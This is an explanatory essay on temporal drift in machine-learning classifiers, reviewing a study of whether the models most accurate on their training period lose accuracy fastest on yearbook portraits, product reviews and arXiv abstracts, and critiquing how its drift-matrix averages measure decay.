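# Do the features that make a model accurate today decay fastest as data change over time?

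## Temporal drift, discriminative features and inductive bias

Temporal drift is change over time in the data a machine-learning model receives. A model trained on examples from one period usually becomes less accurate on cases from later periods, which may look different.

American school yearbooks provide a simple case. In *A Century of Portraits*, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) collected 37,921 front-facing portraits of high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013 and sorted them into men and women. A model for this task takes a portrait as input and returns one of the two labels. The labels are approximate because they record how students looked, as judged first by an automatic classifier and then, in difficult cases, by online workers. *The Big Data of Big Hair* (2019), a piece of data journalism by The Pudding on the same portraits, cautions that a binary tag simplifies gender identity.

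Hair and dress help a great deal with the sorting, and both have changed. Voth and Yanagizawa-Drott (2023), in *Image(s)*, trained a network to recognise style elements in a much larger collection of yearbook portraits. More than 70% of the men wore ties into the late 1960s, but fewer than 10% did by 2010. Long hair on men was very rare in the 1950s and 1960s, spiked in the early 1970s and then fell below 10%. Women favoured long hair in the 1940s and early 1950s and again from the 1970s. Voth and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the share of men in suits declined much as ties did. Ginosar and colleagues describe the suit as men's default dress throughout the twentieth century, but they base this on one averaged image per decade. Male and female styles have converged since the late 1960s, according to a University of Zurich summary of Voth and Yanagizawa-Drott's research. Ties and short hair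 would therefore become less and less useful to a model that learned to rely on them in 1960.

### Accuracy within the period and after it

Suppose developers train a model on portraits up to 1969, its training cutoff. Its in-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on portraits held back from training but from the same years. Its future accuracy is the same share on portraits from 1970 onwards. If the model scores 95% on the held-back portraits and 80% on the later ones, its decay is 15 percentage points.

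In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) split the yearbook portraits at 1970 in this way, and used other dates to split satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and titles of scientific papers. Performance dropped by 20% on average. However, they included only datasets that showed a substantial drop, so this average does not estimate how much drift lowers a typical model's performance.

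### Three kinds of drift

Let X be the input (here, the portrait) and Y the label. Drift can change how often each kind of input occurs, P(X), how often each label occurs, P(Y), or the probability of a label given the input, P(Y|X).

Drift in the inputs is also called covariate shift. Few girls had a beehive in 1935 and many did in the 1960s, but a beehive would have indicated a woman in either period, so the portraits changed while their relation to the label stayed the same. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning under Concept Drift* that such drift does not move the decision boundary, the line that best separates the classes. A model can still lose accuracy because it only approximates that line, and the approximation may be poor where there were few training portraits.

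Drift in label frequencies, or label shift, means that the proportion of women changes while women and men each look as they did before. Women make up 53.4% of the portraits, which Ginosar and colleagues suggest may be because girls were historically more likely to stay at school until graduation. If a classifier correctly classifies 95% of women and 85% of men, its accuracy is 91% in a graduating class with 60% women and 89% in one with 40% women. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes more generally that a shift in class balance alone can trigger alarms in systems that monitor accuracy. The kinds of drift are not entirely separate, since by Bayes' rule a change in the proportion of women also changes the probability that an ambiguous portrait shows a woman.

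The third kind is drift in the relation between input and label. Shoulder-length hair almost always indicated a woman in 1960 but was a much less reliable sign in 1973. The probability that a portrait shows a woman given hair length alone therefore changed a lot, while the probability given the whole portrait, including the face, may hardly have changed. A model that uses only part of the input can thus lose accuracy from a change that would barely affect a model using all of it.

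Many authors reserve the term "concept drift" for this third kind, but Lu and colleagues apply it to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. They add that changes in the inputs and in the relation between inputs and labels often occur together. For example, a new fashion among men produces a new sort of portrait and weakens a cue that used to distinguish men from women.

### Four properties of a feature

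A feature is any property of the input, given or learned, that a model can use to predict the label. Examples include a tie, hair length and the curve of the lips. Four properties of features are easy to confuse.

A feature is discriminative in a given period if its values differ strongly between the classes. Ties, for example, were discriminative in 1955. The Pudding trained a new classifier on each year's portraits, using only a four-number summary of the hair's shape, which provides a way to gauge how discriminative hair shape was each year. The better the classifier performs, the more discriminative hair shape is in that year.

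A relied-on feature carries much weight in a particular model's predictions. It need not be the most discriminative feature available, as Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They built artificial data with two features. One gave the right class 90% of the time; the other was less reliable but easier to extract, because it was larger in scale. When the difference in scale was great enough, networks relied more on the less reliable feature. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, an 18-layer image network relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was the poorer guide. Linear models showed little of this bias, and adding layers to nonlinear ones increased it.

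A stable feature keeps the same relation to the label over time, and whether it does can depend on how it is measured. Ginosar and colleagues measured smiles by the angle of the lips and found that both sexes smiled more as the century went on, with women smiling more than men throughout. A smile that is broad for its year is therefore weak but lasting evidence that the person is a woman. However, a fixed cut-off for the angle that suited the 1930s would misclassify more and more men as women. In *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, Cai and Ye (2025) draw a similar distinction between a salary's fixed value and whether it counts as a high income, which depends on what others earn at the time.

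A localised feature, such as a tie below the chin, occupies a small part of the input. The outline of the hair is less localised because it runs around most of the head.

None of these properties implies another. For example, a model trained on portraits up to 1960 might depend on ties, and also on the overall brightness of the print because the photographers in its training data happened to light boys a little darker. The table compares these two features with three that the model ignores. The last three rows are invented.

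| Feature | Discriminative in 1955 | Relied on by this model | Stable | Localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Outline of the hair | yes | no | no | no |
| Brightness of the print | no, only a slight difference | yes | no, changes with the photographer | no |
| Plain backdrop, the same for everyone | no | no | yes, unrelated to sex in every year | no |
| Class pin, slightly commoner among girls one year and boys the next | no | no | no | yes |

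The tie matters most for what follows because it is localised, strongly discriminative and unstable, so a model that relies on it will decay. The other rows show that this combination needs to be checked for each dataset and model. A small, discriminative feature can do no harm later, either because it is stable or because the model does not use it.

### Spurious features and two kinds of overfitting

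"Spurious" is a separate term with several meanings. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) explains that in statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two variables. For example, the height of the tide and the brightness of the night correlate only because both follow the phase of the moon, yet the correlation is steady enough to predict one from the other. Bell and Wang found four looser uses in machine-learning papers, where researchers call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, differs from what a person would use, or does social harm.

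A spurious feature can be highly discriminative. Bell and Wang describe a pneumonia detection model that had learned to use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of chest X-rays. Both the token's position and the frequency of the disease varied between hospitals. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove for a class of regression models that learning spurious correlations can improve performance on data from the training distribution. For decay over time, whether a feature is causal matters less than whether its relation to the label lasts, and the tide example shows that a feature can have one of these properties without the other.

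Overfitting also has two senses here. A model overfits to its sample when it learns accidents of individual training portraits, such as a scratch on one print. Testing on held-back portraits from the same years reveals this, and training on more portraits from those years reduces it. A model can also overfit to a period, by learning regularities that hold for nearly everyone in those years but fail afterwards. Held-back portraits from the same years cannot reveal this, because the boys in them wear ties too, and training on more portraits from the 1950s would only reinforce the rule. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compares the decay of its most accurate portrait models to this second kind of overfitting.

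### Model families and their inductive biases

Many rules fit the same training portraits equally well. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "inductive bias" for whatever leads a learning method to prefer one of these rules independently of the data. The bias can come from the training procedure as well as from the architecture, the way a network connects its units. It helps a model learn from fewer examples if it suits the data and hinders learning if it doesn't.

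- **Multilayer perceptron.** It turns the image into one long list of pixel values and connects every value to every unit of the next layer. Its bias is weak, since nothing in the design marks neighbouring pixels as related.
- **Convolutional network.** It slides small filters across the image, so that each unit combines neighbouring pixels and the same filter detects a pattern wherever it occurs. Residual networks are a deeper variant with connections that skip layers.
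- **Recurrent network.** It processes a sequence, such as the words of a review, one element at a time, applying the same rule at each step and carrying forward a summary of what came before.
- **Transformer.** It lets every element of the input draw directly on every other, through a mechanism called self-attention, and so assumes little about which elements belong together.

Convolutional networks and vision transformers differ only in degree in their preference for local structure. Each layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring inputs, but it also widens the area a unit draws on, so later features can cover large parts of the image. Vision transformers usually cut the image into square patches, which keeps some preference for neighbouring pixels. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) removed this remaining preference in *An Image is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches* by treating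 every pixel as a separate element. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 83.7% with two-by-two patches to 86.4% with single pixels, though using single pixels required much more computation. A model can therefore be accurate without a built-in preference for local structure, although such a preference is useful.

All of these networks can learn the portrait task from scratch. The alternative is to use a frozen pretrained encoder, a network already trained on other data, usually a very large collection, and then left unchanged. The encoder converts each portrait into a list of numbers, its features, and training on the yearbooks adjusts only how a small final layer weights those features to predict a label. With DINOv3-S, one of the encoders in Holzinger and Colletti's study, training fits only 770 of 21.6 million parameters.

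Freezing pretrained layers can reduce accuracy. Ginosar and colleagues used a pretrained network to predict the year of a woman's portrait from 83 possibilities. Training only the last layer gave 6.18% accuracy, and training all layers gave 11.31%.

### Measures of performance

Those percentages are better than they look, because the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, is only 1.2% with 83 equally likely years. With two equally common classes it is 50%, so a model that starts at 70% can lose 20 points before it does no better than guessing, while one that starts at 95% can lose 45.

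Accuracy is misleading when one class is much more common than the others, because a model can score well by always predicting that class. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, avoids this problem. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen member of a class a higher score for that class than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For numerical predictions, such as the number of stars in a product review, a common measure is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between prediction and truth, averaged over all cases. Decay here means a rise in this error.

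Holzinger and Colletti argue, from experiments on portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts, that the models that perform best on data from the training period decay fastest because they rely on localised, highly discriminative features, which often change the most. Whether these models lose the most accuracy is a separate question from whether they fall below the models they used to beat, which would be a rank reversal. If one model falls from 95% to 80% and another from 75% to 70%, the first loses three times as much accuracy but is still ten points ahead.

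## The argument and the experiment behind it

Holzinger and Colletti ask whether networks with different inductive biases lose accuracy at different rates as data change, and whether frozen pretrained encoders keep their accuracy better than networks trained directly on the data. QCDS 2026, a meeting on classification under shifting data, accepted the paper. Their answer to the first question consists of three premises and a practical conclusion drawn from them.

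1. Models with a strong inductive bias lead within the training period, because the bias leads them to extract localised features that separate the classes well.
2. Those features are often the ones that change most over time.
3. These models therefore lose accuracy fastest once the data come from later periods.
4. The model with the best held-out score at training time is thus often the least robust one in use.

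The experiments measure which models are most accurate within the training period and which lose the most accuracy afterwards, but not which features change. Premise 2 therefore rests on general knowledge of the data, such as the decline of ties, and on maps of the pixels that most affect each network's output.

The step to premise 3 also relies on the unstated assumption that the convolutional network gets more of its accuracy from the features that fade than the multilayer perceptron does. If both networks got ten points of their accuracy from ties, both would lose those ten points when ties disappeared, however discriminative ties had been, and the convolutional network would not decay faster.

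Holzinger and Colletti make two statements about accuracy and decay that are hard to reconcile. They write that on the portraits, a sharper lead within the period means faster erosion, but in their conclusion they write that in-distribution accuracy does not predict robustness. If bigger leads always eroded faster, high accuracy would reliably predict fast decay. Both statements can be true if the strength of the bias drives decay and a strong bias raises accuracy on some tasks but not on others.

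### The drift matrix

A single split, such as the one at 1970, shows how one model performs after one date. To measure decay from many starting points, Holzinger and Colletti cut each dataset's timeline into periods. For each period, they trained a model on all the data up to the period's end and tested it on every period, earlier and later. The scores form a square table called the drift matrix, where M_ij is the score on period j of the model trained on data up to the end of period i. Here is an invented example with three periods.

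| Trained up to | Tested on 1950s | Tested on 1960s | Tested on 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 96% | 90% | 76% |
| 1960s | 95% | 94% | 80% |
| 1970s | 94% | 93% | 92% |

The diagonal entries (96%, 94% and 92%) come from the last period in each model's training data. Their average, 94%, is the in-distribution score. The entries to the right of the diagonal (90%, 76% and 80%) come from periods after the cutoff, and their average, 82%, is the future score. Decay is the difference, 12 points. In symbols:

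- in-distribution score = mean of M_ii over all i
- future score = mean of M_ij over all pairs with j > i
- decay = in-distribution score − future score

For error measures, the subtraction is reversed. Neither average includes the entries to the left of the diagonal, which are used to check that a model still performs well on the older parts of its training period.

Within each period, 70% of the examples went into training and 30% into a test set, with the same split for every model. Tests on the training period use only the 30%, while tests on later periods use all the examples, because none of them were in the training data. For a model trained on portraits from 1905 to 1950, the in-distribution score comes only from the held-out portraits of 1950, so the measured decay will be larger if 1950 happens to be an unusually easy year.

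Drift matrices were used earlier in continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, tested a model on all tasks after it finished learning each one, partly to measure how much its performance on earlier tasks had dropped. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, filled the same kind of table with scores on photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. They reported the same two averages as Holzinger and Colletti, one along the diagonal and one over all later periods. But they recommended a different figure, the average score on the next period, because developers usually deploy a model soon after training it. Yao and colleagues similarly averaged over a fixed number of upcoming periods.

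Averaging over all future periods makes the time horizon depend on the length of the dataset. With K periods, the average gap between training cutoff and test period is (K + 1)/3 periods, which is about 35 years for the portraits, nine years for the scientific abstracts and three and a half years for the product reviews. Decay figures from different datasets are therefore not comparable, even when they are on the same scale.

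Training on all past data also affects what the matrix measures. *Modyn* (Böther, Robroek, Holzinger and colleagues, 2023), a paper on software for retraining models as data arrive, had already included a matrix for the yearbook portraits. Models trained on portraits from before the 1970s lost accuracy in that decade, and the paper suggests changing hairstyles as a possible cause. But models trained on recent portraits also did badly on old ones, because each update used only the portraits that had arrived since the previous update. Training on all past data largely avoids this second kind of loss, but it also gives models with later cutoffs more training data, so differences between cutoffs reflect both the passage of time and the amount of data. Comparisons between architectures at the same cutoff avoid this problem because the models have the same training data.

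### The data and the models

The three datasets differ in almost every respect except that each example has a date.

| | Yearbook | Amazon Reviews | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | portrait, 32 × 32 pixels | text of a product review | title and abstract of a paper |
| Prediction | man or woman | one to five stars | any of seven subject categories |
| Span | 1905 to 2013 | 2014 to 2023 | 2000 to 2025 |
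| Periods | 104 years | 20 half-years | 26 years |
| Measure | accuracy | balanced squared error | macro AUC |
| Models × random seeds | 21 × 5 | 19 × 3 | 20 × 3 |

For the portraits, Holzinger and Colletti kept every year with enough pictures, going back to 1905. Yao and colleagues had dropped 1905 to 1929 because those years had so few portraits. Including them lengthens the timeline but adds cutoffs at which no architecture has enough examples to learn the task. With a cutoff of 1905, every model scored between 44% and 51% on later portraits, which is no better than guessing.

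The population shown in the portraits changes over time, as do hair and clothes, so a drop in accuracy could come from either change. Ginosar and colleagues note that fewer than 10% of American 18-year-olds graduated from high school in the early 1900s, compared with almost 50% by the end of the 1960s. Most African Americans, especially in the South, were outside the standard high-school system until the middle of the century.

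Dividing the portraits 70/30 within each year may also inflate the measured decay, because portraits from the same yearbook can end up in both the training and test sets. If a photographer lit boys and girls differently, that quirk would help a model on held-out portraits from the same yearbook but not on later ones, and the lost accuracy would count as decay even though no fashion had changed. When Ginosar and colleagues trained a network to date portraits, they kept training and test pictures from the same school at least ten years apart so that the network could not use quirks of photography or scanning.

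Holzinger and Colletti sampled 300,000 reviews in seven product categories from the Amazon collection of 571.54 million. Most ratings are five stars, so an ordinary average error would mostly reflect how well a model predicts five-star ratings. To avoid this, the two researchers computed the squared error separately for each rating and gave all five ratings equal weight. A model that predicts three stars for every review has an error of 2.0 on this measure, since its squared errors for the five ratings are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. All the models trained on the reviews had errors well below that.

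arXiv is an online repository of scientific papers. From its 176 subject categories, Holzinger and Colletti kept machine learning, computer vision, artificial intelligence, quantum physics, relativity, and two branches of high-energy physics. A paper can belong to several at once. They computed an AUC for each category and averaged the seven with equal weight, which is what "macro" means here.

The experiment trained four families of image networks from scratch on the portrait task: multilayer perceptrons (MLP), convolutional networks (CNN), residual networks and vision transformers. Each family had a small, medium and large version (S, M and L), with between 75,000 and 2.2 million trainable parameters. The experiment also included nine frozen encoders.

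Each period had too few examples to train the text models from scratch, so all four families work on the output of RoBERTa, a frozen language model from 2019 that converts each word or part of a word into a list of 768 numbers. The feed-forward network (FFN) averages these lists, which discards word order. A text version of the convolutional network detects short phrases. The other two families are transformers and recurrent networks, which here process the text in both directions.

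With this arrangement, the families differ only in what they do with the same numbers. It also weakens the separation between past and future. A model with a cutoff of 2005 is trained on no labelled papers from after 2005, but it uses an encoder whose own training text extends well beyond that date. The portrait networks trained from scratch do not benefit from later data in this way.

Holzinger and Colletti trained each network for a fixed number of passes through the data, using one optimisation method for images and a close variant for text, so that tuning would not favour a particular architecture. They repeated every run with several random seeds, which determine a network's starting values among other things, and averaged the results. The design requires about 13,600 trained networks, counting every model, seed and cutoff.

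### How much the models lost

The table gives the results most relevant to the argument. The starting score is the future score plus the decay, except for the reviews, where lower scores are better and the starting score is the future score minus the decay.

| Dataset | Model | Start | Future | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | CNN-L | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 points |
| Yearbook | CNN-M | 92.3% | 78.4% | 13.9 points |
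| Yearbook | MLP-S | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 points |
| Amazon Reviews | BiLSTM-M (recurrent) | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 |
| Amazon Reviews | FFN-L | 0.759 | 0.848 | 0.089 |
| Amazon Reviews | FFN-S | 0.766 | 0.841 | 0.075 |
| arXiv | BiLSTM-M (recurrent) | 98.1% | 95.2% | 2.9 points |
| arXiv | FFN-L | 97.6% | 94.9% | 2.7 points |
| arXiv | FFN-S | 97.3% | 93.9% | 3.4 points |

On the portraits, the models at the extremes fit the argument well. Holzinger and Colletti report starting accuracies of about 92.8% for CNN-M and CNN-L, slightly above the sums in the table, and about 69.3% for MLP-S. The two convolutional networks lost almost twice as many percentage points as MLP-S, which lost the least of all 21 models. (The paper's text once gives the starting accuracy of MLP-S as 62.3%, but that is its accuracy on later portraits.) Holzinger and Colletti attribute the larger loss to changes in hairstyles,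 clothing and image quality.

Even so, both convolutional networks were more than 16 points ahead of MLP-S on later portraits. On these averages they decayed faster, but no ranks reversed, so "least robust" in premise 4 can only mean losing the most accuracy, not ending with the lowest accuracy.

The losses also depended heavily on the cutoff. CNN-M lost 17.4 points when trained on portraits up to 1944 but gained 2.0 when trained on portraits up to 1978. The gain may have occurred because long hair became rarer again among men, which made later portraits easier to classify than those from 1978.

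The matrix entries can also be grouped by the gap between cutoff and test year. Holzinger and Colletti call the result a forgetting curve, although the data change and the models do not. The convolutional and residual networks start near 90% accuracy at a gap of zero and fall most steeply. The curves cross at larger gaps, and at the longest gaps every model is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

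This looks like the rank reversal missing from the averages, but the far end of the curves is weak evidence for it. A gap of 90 years is possible only for models with a cutoff in the first years of the collection, when portraits were scarcest. These models may score 50% on distant years because they never learned the task well, rather than because useful cues stopped being predictive.

On the product reviews, the recurrent networks and transformers fitted the training period best. A small recurrent network called BiGRU-S had the lowest error, at 0.680. A small transformer had an error of 0.686, and the feed-forward networks were at about 0.76. Word order helps to predict a rating because phrases such as "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words but have opposite meanings. The recurrent networks also lost the most accuracy over time, up to 0.128, compared with 0.075 to 0.089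 for the feed-forward networks.

The gap in decay between the two families was widest for the earliest cutoff. For models trained only on the first half of 2014, error rose by an average of 0.242 in the recurrent family and 0.117 in the feed-forward family. For models trained on data through the first half of 2023, the rises were 0.059 and 0.056. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the narrowing to the fewer years that remain after a later cutoff. The amount of training data may also contribute, because the 2014 models had one half-year of data and the 2023 models had nineteen.

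They also report that the ranking reverses far enough into the future, when the models that fitted the reviews best are among the least accurate. The ranking does not reverse over all later periods combined, since the small transformer had the lowest future error of the 19 models, at 0.776.

The reviews fit premise 1 only loosely. A tie is localised because it occupies a few pixels, whereas the recurrent networks' advantage comes from how they combine words across a whole review. Holzinger and Colletti therefore refer to features specific to the period when they generalise across datasets. That wording covers both cases, but it makes premise 2 close to true by definition, because a feature specific to one period changes afterwards. To make the argument testable, someone has to identify the features by another property, such as their size or how well they separate the classes, and then check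 whether they change more than the rest.

### Why arXiv counts as support

The pattern does not appear in the scientific abstracts. All four model families trained on the data started with an AUC between about 97.2% and 98.1% and lost between 2.7 and 3.4 points. The recurrent networks lost no more than the feed-forward ones, although the two had differed on the reviews.

Holzinger and Colletti treat this as an exception that their account predicts. Assigning a paper to a subject is close to recognising its topic, which RoBERTa's output already contains. A paper that mentions quarks and scattering belongs to high-energy physics whatever the word order, so a network that uses word order gains little over an average of the words. They argue that when a stronger bias doesn't improve accuracy within the period, the network forms no extra features tied to that period, and so has no extra accuracy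 to lose as the data change.

The result helps to rule out the possibility that recurrent networks decay quickly whatever the task, since they did not do so here. Their faster decay on the reviews must then have something to do with what they learned there. Both tasks used the same frozen RoBERTa, so a shared encoder does not by itself make all architectures decay alike.

Equal decay is weaker as support for the account, because it has other explanations. One, which Holzinger and Colletti mention, is that the later papers stay close to the training data because RoBERTa had learned the field's vocabulary before any of the networks on top of it began training. If so, there was little drift to expose a difference between the families, and the dataset can't show that models with nothing to gain also have nothing to lose.

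The task may also have been too easy to separate the models. It had three categories from computer science and four from physics, so many of the comparisons that make up an AUC are between papers from distant fields, which any of the networks can rank correctly. Yao and colleagues gave their models a harder version, with 172 categories and only the title as input, and performance on it dropped substantially. *Modyn* reports a slow decline over time on a similar task with 172 categories. Running all four families on the harder version would be a better test. If word order then helped within the period, the account predicts that the networks using it would decay faster. If they did not, that would be evidence against premise 3.

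### Limitations stated in the paper

Holzinger and Colletti describe the study as a first systematic pass. It covers the most common architectures, but only three datasets and two kinds of data. The text tasks are the most restricted. They have few labels, use samples instead of the full collections, and span much less time than the century of portraits. Holzinger and Colletti caution against reading too much into the absolute scores, because every text model uses the same RoBERTa output.

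They also studied models that receive no updates after the cutoff. A company that retrains every year would see only the first year of each model's decline, so it might do best with an architecture that is accurate at first, even if its accuracy declines later. They therefore recommend considering the time until the next retraining when choosing a model, and leave the question of when to retrain to systems such as *Modyn*.

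They used three to five seeds per model and ran no formal significance tests. They ask readers to rely on patterns across model families rather than the exact rank of any one model, because chance and the training settings could change the finer rankings. For example, the largest vision transformer started about six points below the smallest, which suggests that the fixed training recipe did not suit it.

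A more serious problem for the argument is that the strength of the bias and the size of the network are partly confounded. The smallest MLP, CNN and residual network each decayed less than larger networks of the same type. The study's most striking contrast is between MLP-S, which has 98,000 parameters and lost 7.1 points, and CNN-L, which has 2.1 million and lost 13.7. MLP-L has as many parameters as CNN-L and lost nearly as much, 12.2 points, despite having no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. Much of the difference between MLP-S and CNN-L could therefore come from how much a network can learn rather than from which features its design favours. Holzinger and Colletti propose comparing pairs of networks matched in capacity to separate the two effects.

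Finally, they call their analysis descriptive rather than mechanistic. They measured how much accuracy each model lost but did not isolate the cues responsible. A direct test would change only one cue, for example by covering the collar in every portrait used for training or testing. If ties made the convolutional networks decay faster, covering them should lower those networks' accuracy within the training period and remove much of their extra loss afterwards.

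## How the measure of decay changes the answer

The claim that the most accurate models decay fastest could mean that they lose the most percentage points, lose the largest share of what they had learned, have the largest proportional increase in errors, or fall furthest in a ranking. Holzinger and Colletti measure decay in percentage points. The calculations below, which are not in their paper, apply other measures to its published tables.

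### Points, shares, errors and ranks

The table covers seven of the 21 portrait models. The margin is the starting accuracy minus the 50% expected from guessing.

| Model | Start | Future | Points lost | Share of margin lost | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-L | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% | 2.9 |
| CNN-M | 92.3% | 78.4% | 13.9 | 33% | 2.8 |
| ResNet-L | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 | 35% | 2.4 |
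| MLP-L | 84.9% | 72.7% | 12.2 | 35% | 1.8 |
| MLP-S | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% | 1.2 |
| ViT-L | 68.3% | 60.3% | 8.0 | 44% | 1.3 |
| DINOv3-S (frozen) | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% | 1.2 |

In points, the argument holds. CNN-M, ResNet-L and CNN-L had the three largest losses of all 21 models.

How many points a model loses depends partly on how far above guessing it started. MLP-S started 19.4 points above guessing and CNN-L started 42.7. MLP-S lost about 37% of that margin and CNN-L about 32%. Ranking the models by this share instead of by points largely reverses their order. CNN-L moves from the third-largest loss to the second-smallest, and only ConvNeXt-S, a frozen encoder, lost a smaller share. The convolutional and residual networks lost 32% to 35% of their margins, the multilayer perceptrons 35% to 37%, and the vision transformers trained on the portraits 39% to 44%.

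These shares can be read as the share of portraits that a model reliably classifies correctly, if it labels the rest at random and gets half of them right. As CNN-L's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 79.0%, this share fell from 85.4% to 58.0%. For MLP-S, it fell from 38.8% to 24.6%. Real networks do not divide portraits so neatly, but this simplification gives a useful baseline for premise 3. If drift reduced every model's share by the same proportion, the most accurate model would lose the most points of accuracy even if its features were no less stable than the others'. CNN-L would have lost 15.6 points if its share had shrunk by the same proportion as MLP-S's, but it lost 13.7. The fact that CNN-L lost more points than MLP-S is therefore not evidence that it relied on less stable features.

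Error rates favour the argument again, and more strongly than points do. The errors of CNN-L nearly tripled, from 7.3% to 21.0% of portraits, while those of MLP-S rose by less than a quarter, from 30.6% to 37.7%. This would matter to an office that has to correct every mistake by hand and has hired staff for the original number. (Some researchers use a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.)

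Ranks hardly change on average. CNN-L led the 21 models both at the start and afterwards. The 14 models with the best starting accuracy finished in the same order, and only three models changed rank. Four of the 210 possible pairs of models swapped places, and the future accuracies within each of those pairs differed by at most 0.6 points. A developer who planned never to retrain would have done well to pick the model with the best held-out score.

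The choice of scale matters less on the product reviews, where the recurrent network BiLSTM-M decayed faster than the feed-forward FFN-S on every scale. Predicting three stars for every review gives an error of 2.0, which is a natural reference point. BiLSTM-M lost 9.8% of its advantage over that prediction, and FFN-S lost 6.1%. BiLSTM-M's error grew by 18%, and FFN-S's grew by 10%.

### A flaw in the averages

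All of these figures start from the same two averages, which weight the cutoffs differently. The in-distribution score includes one entry per cutoff, so every cutoff counts equally. The future score includes one entry for each period after each cutoff, so earlier cutoffs count more. With 104 periods, the model with the first cutoff supplies 103 entries and the model with the second-to-last cutoff supplies one. If every cell of the portrait matrix is filled, the earlier half of the cutoffs supplies 50% of the entries in the in-distribution score and 75% of those in the future score.

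Because training is cumulative, models with earlier cutoffs are trained on less data. The future score gives more weight to these models, so the difference between the scores can be positive even if the world doesn't change.

An invented example with no drift shows this. There are three periods, and a model's accuracy depends only on how much training data it had. It scores 50% with the first training cutoff, 70% with the second and 90% with the third, whichever period it is tested on.

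| Trained up to | Tested on period 1 | Tested on period 2 | Tested on period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Period 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Period 3 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The in-distribution score is the mean of 50, 70 and 90, or 70%, and the future score is the mean of 50, 50 and 70, or 56.7%. The apparent decay is 13.3 points, although no model's score falls from one period to the next. A slower learner that scores 50%, 60% and 70% has an in-distribution score of 60%, a future score of 53.3% and an apparent decay of 6.7 points. The architecture that gains more from extra data therefore seems to decay twice as fast.

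In general, if accuracy rises by b points with each cutoff, the apparent decay is b(K + 1)/6. This is b times the difference between the average cutoff number behind the in-distribution score, (K + 1)/2, and the average behind the future score, (K + 1)/3. With b = 20 and K = 3, the apparent decay is again 13.3 points.

Real networks learn most at the start and then level off, which makes the effect smaller. A network that guesses for the first ten of 104 cutoffs and scores 90% from then on would show a decay of 3.5 points without any drift, and one that scores 70% instead would show 1.8. The portrait models resemble this pair. CNN-L scored 50.0% on its own period with a cutoff of 1905 and 97.1% with a cutoff of 1944, whereas MLP-S went from 40.0% to 65.8%. Part of the 6.6-point difference between their decay figures therefore probably comes from learning rather than drift. Its size depends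 on how quickly each network improved between 1905 and 1944, which the paper's tables do not include.

Measuring the loss as a share of the margin partly avoids the problem. In the three-period example, both learners lose two-thirds of their margin, so the shares are equal, though far too high. A more direct fix is to subtract each model's mean future score from its own starting score, then average these differences with equal weight for every cutoff. Both invented learners then have a decay of zero. Holzinger and Colletti have made the full matrices public, so other researchers could run this calculation on all 104 cutoffs.

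The forgetting curves, which plot accuracy against the gap between cutoff and test period, share the flaw. Holzinger and Colletti write that averaging over all cutoffs at each gap makes the curve independent of the training period and of how hard any single test period is. But the available cutoffs change with the gap, from all of them at zero to only the first at the longest gap. In the example without drift, the faster learner's curve falls from 70% to 60% to 50%, and the slower learner's from 60% to 55% to 50%. The curves for the portraits look much the same, with the better network starting higher, falling more steeply and meeting the other one. The test periods also change, because a gap of 50 years rules out every test year in the first half of the century.

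### What single cutoffs show

Looking at one cutoff at a time removes the weighting problem, because each model's starting and future accuracy then come from the same training data. The next table gives the average decay, in points, of each family of portrait models trained from scratch. A negative figure is a gain in accuracy.

| Family | Cutoff 1944 | Cutoff 1978 | Cutoff 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
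| Convolutional | 16.7 | −5.3 | −6.4 |
| Residual | 16.2 | −1.4 | −7.1 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 12.4 | −4.8 | −5.3 |
| Vision transformer | 20.3 | −5.9 | −8.4 |

With a cutoff of 1978 or 2012, every family did better on later portraits than on portraits from its last training year, and the frozen encoders did too on average. The positive decay in the overall averages must come from earlier cutoffs.

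For 1978, the most likely reason is still that men's long hair had only recently passed its peak, so later portraits were easier. For 2012, the reason may be a small test sample. The starting scores for that year are all multiples of 1/190, which is what 38 held-out portraits and five runs per model would produce. At an accuracy of 90%, a sample of 38 has a standard error of about five points. All the models were tested on the same portraits, so a few ambiguous faces would have lowered every family's starting score. The sample for 1905 was even smaller. Every starting score for that year is a multiple of 10%, which suggests two held-out portraits.

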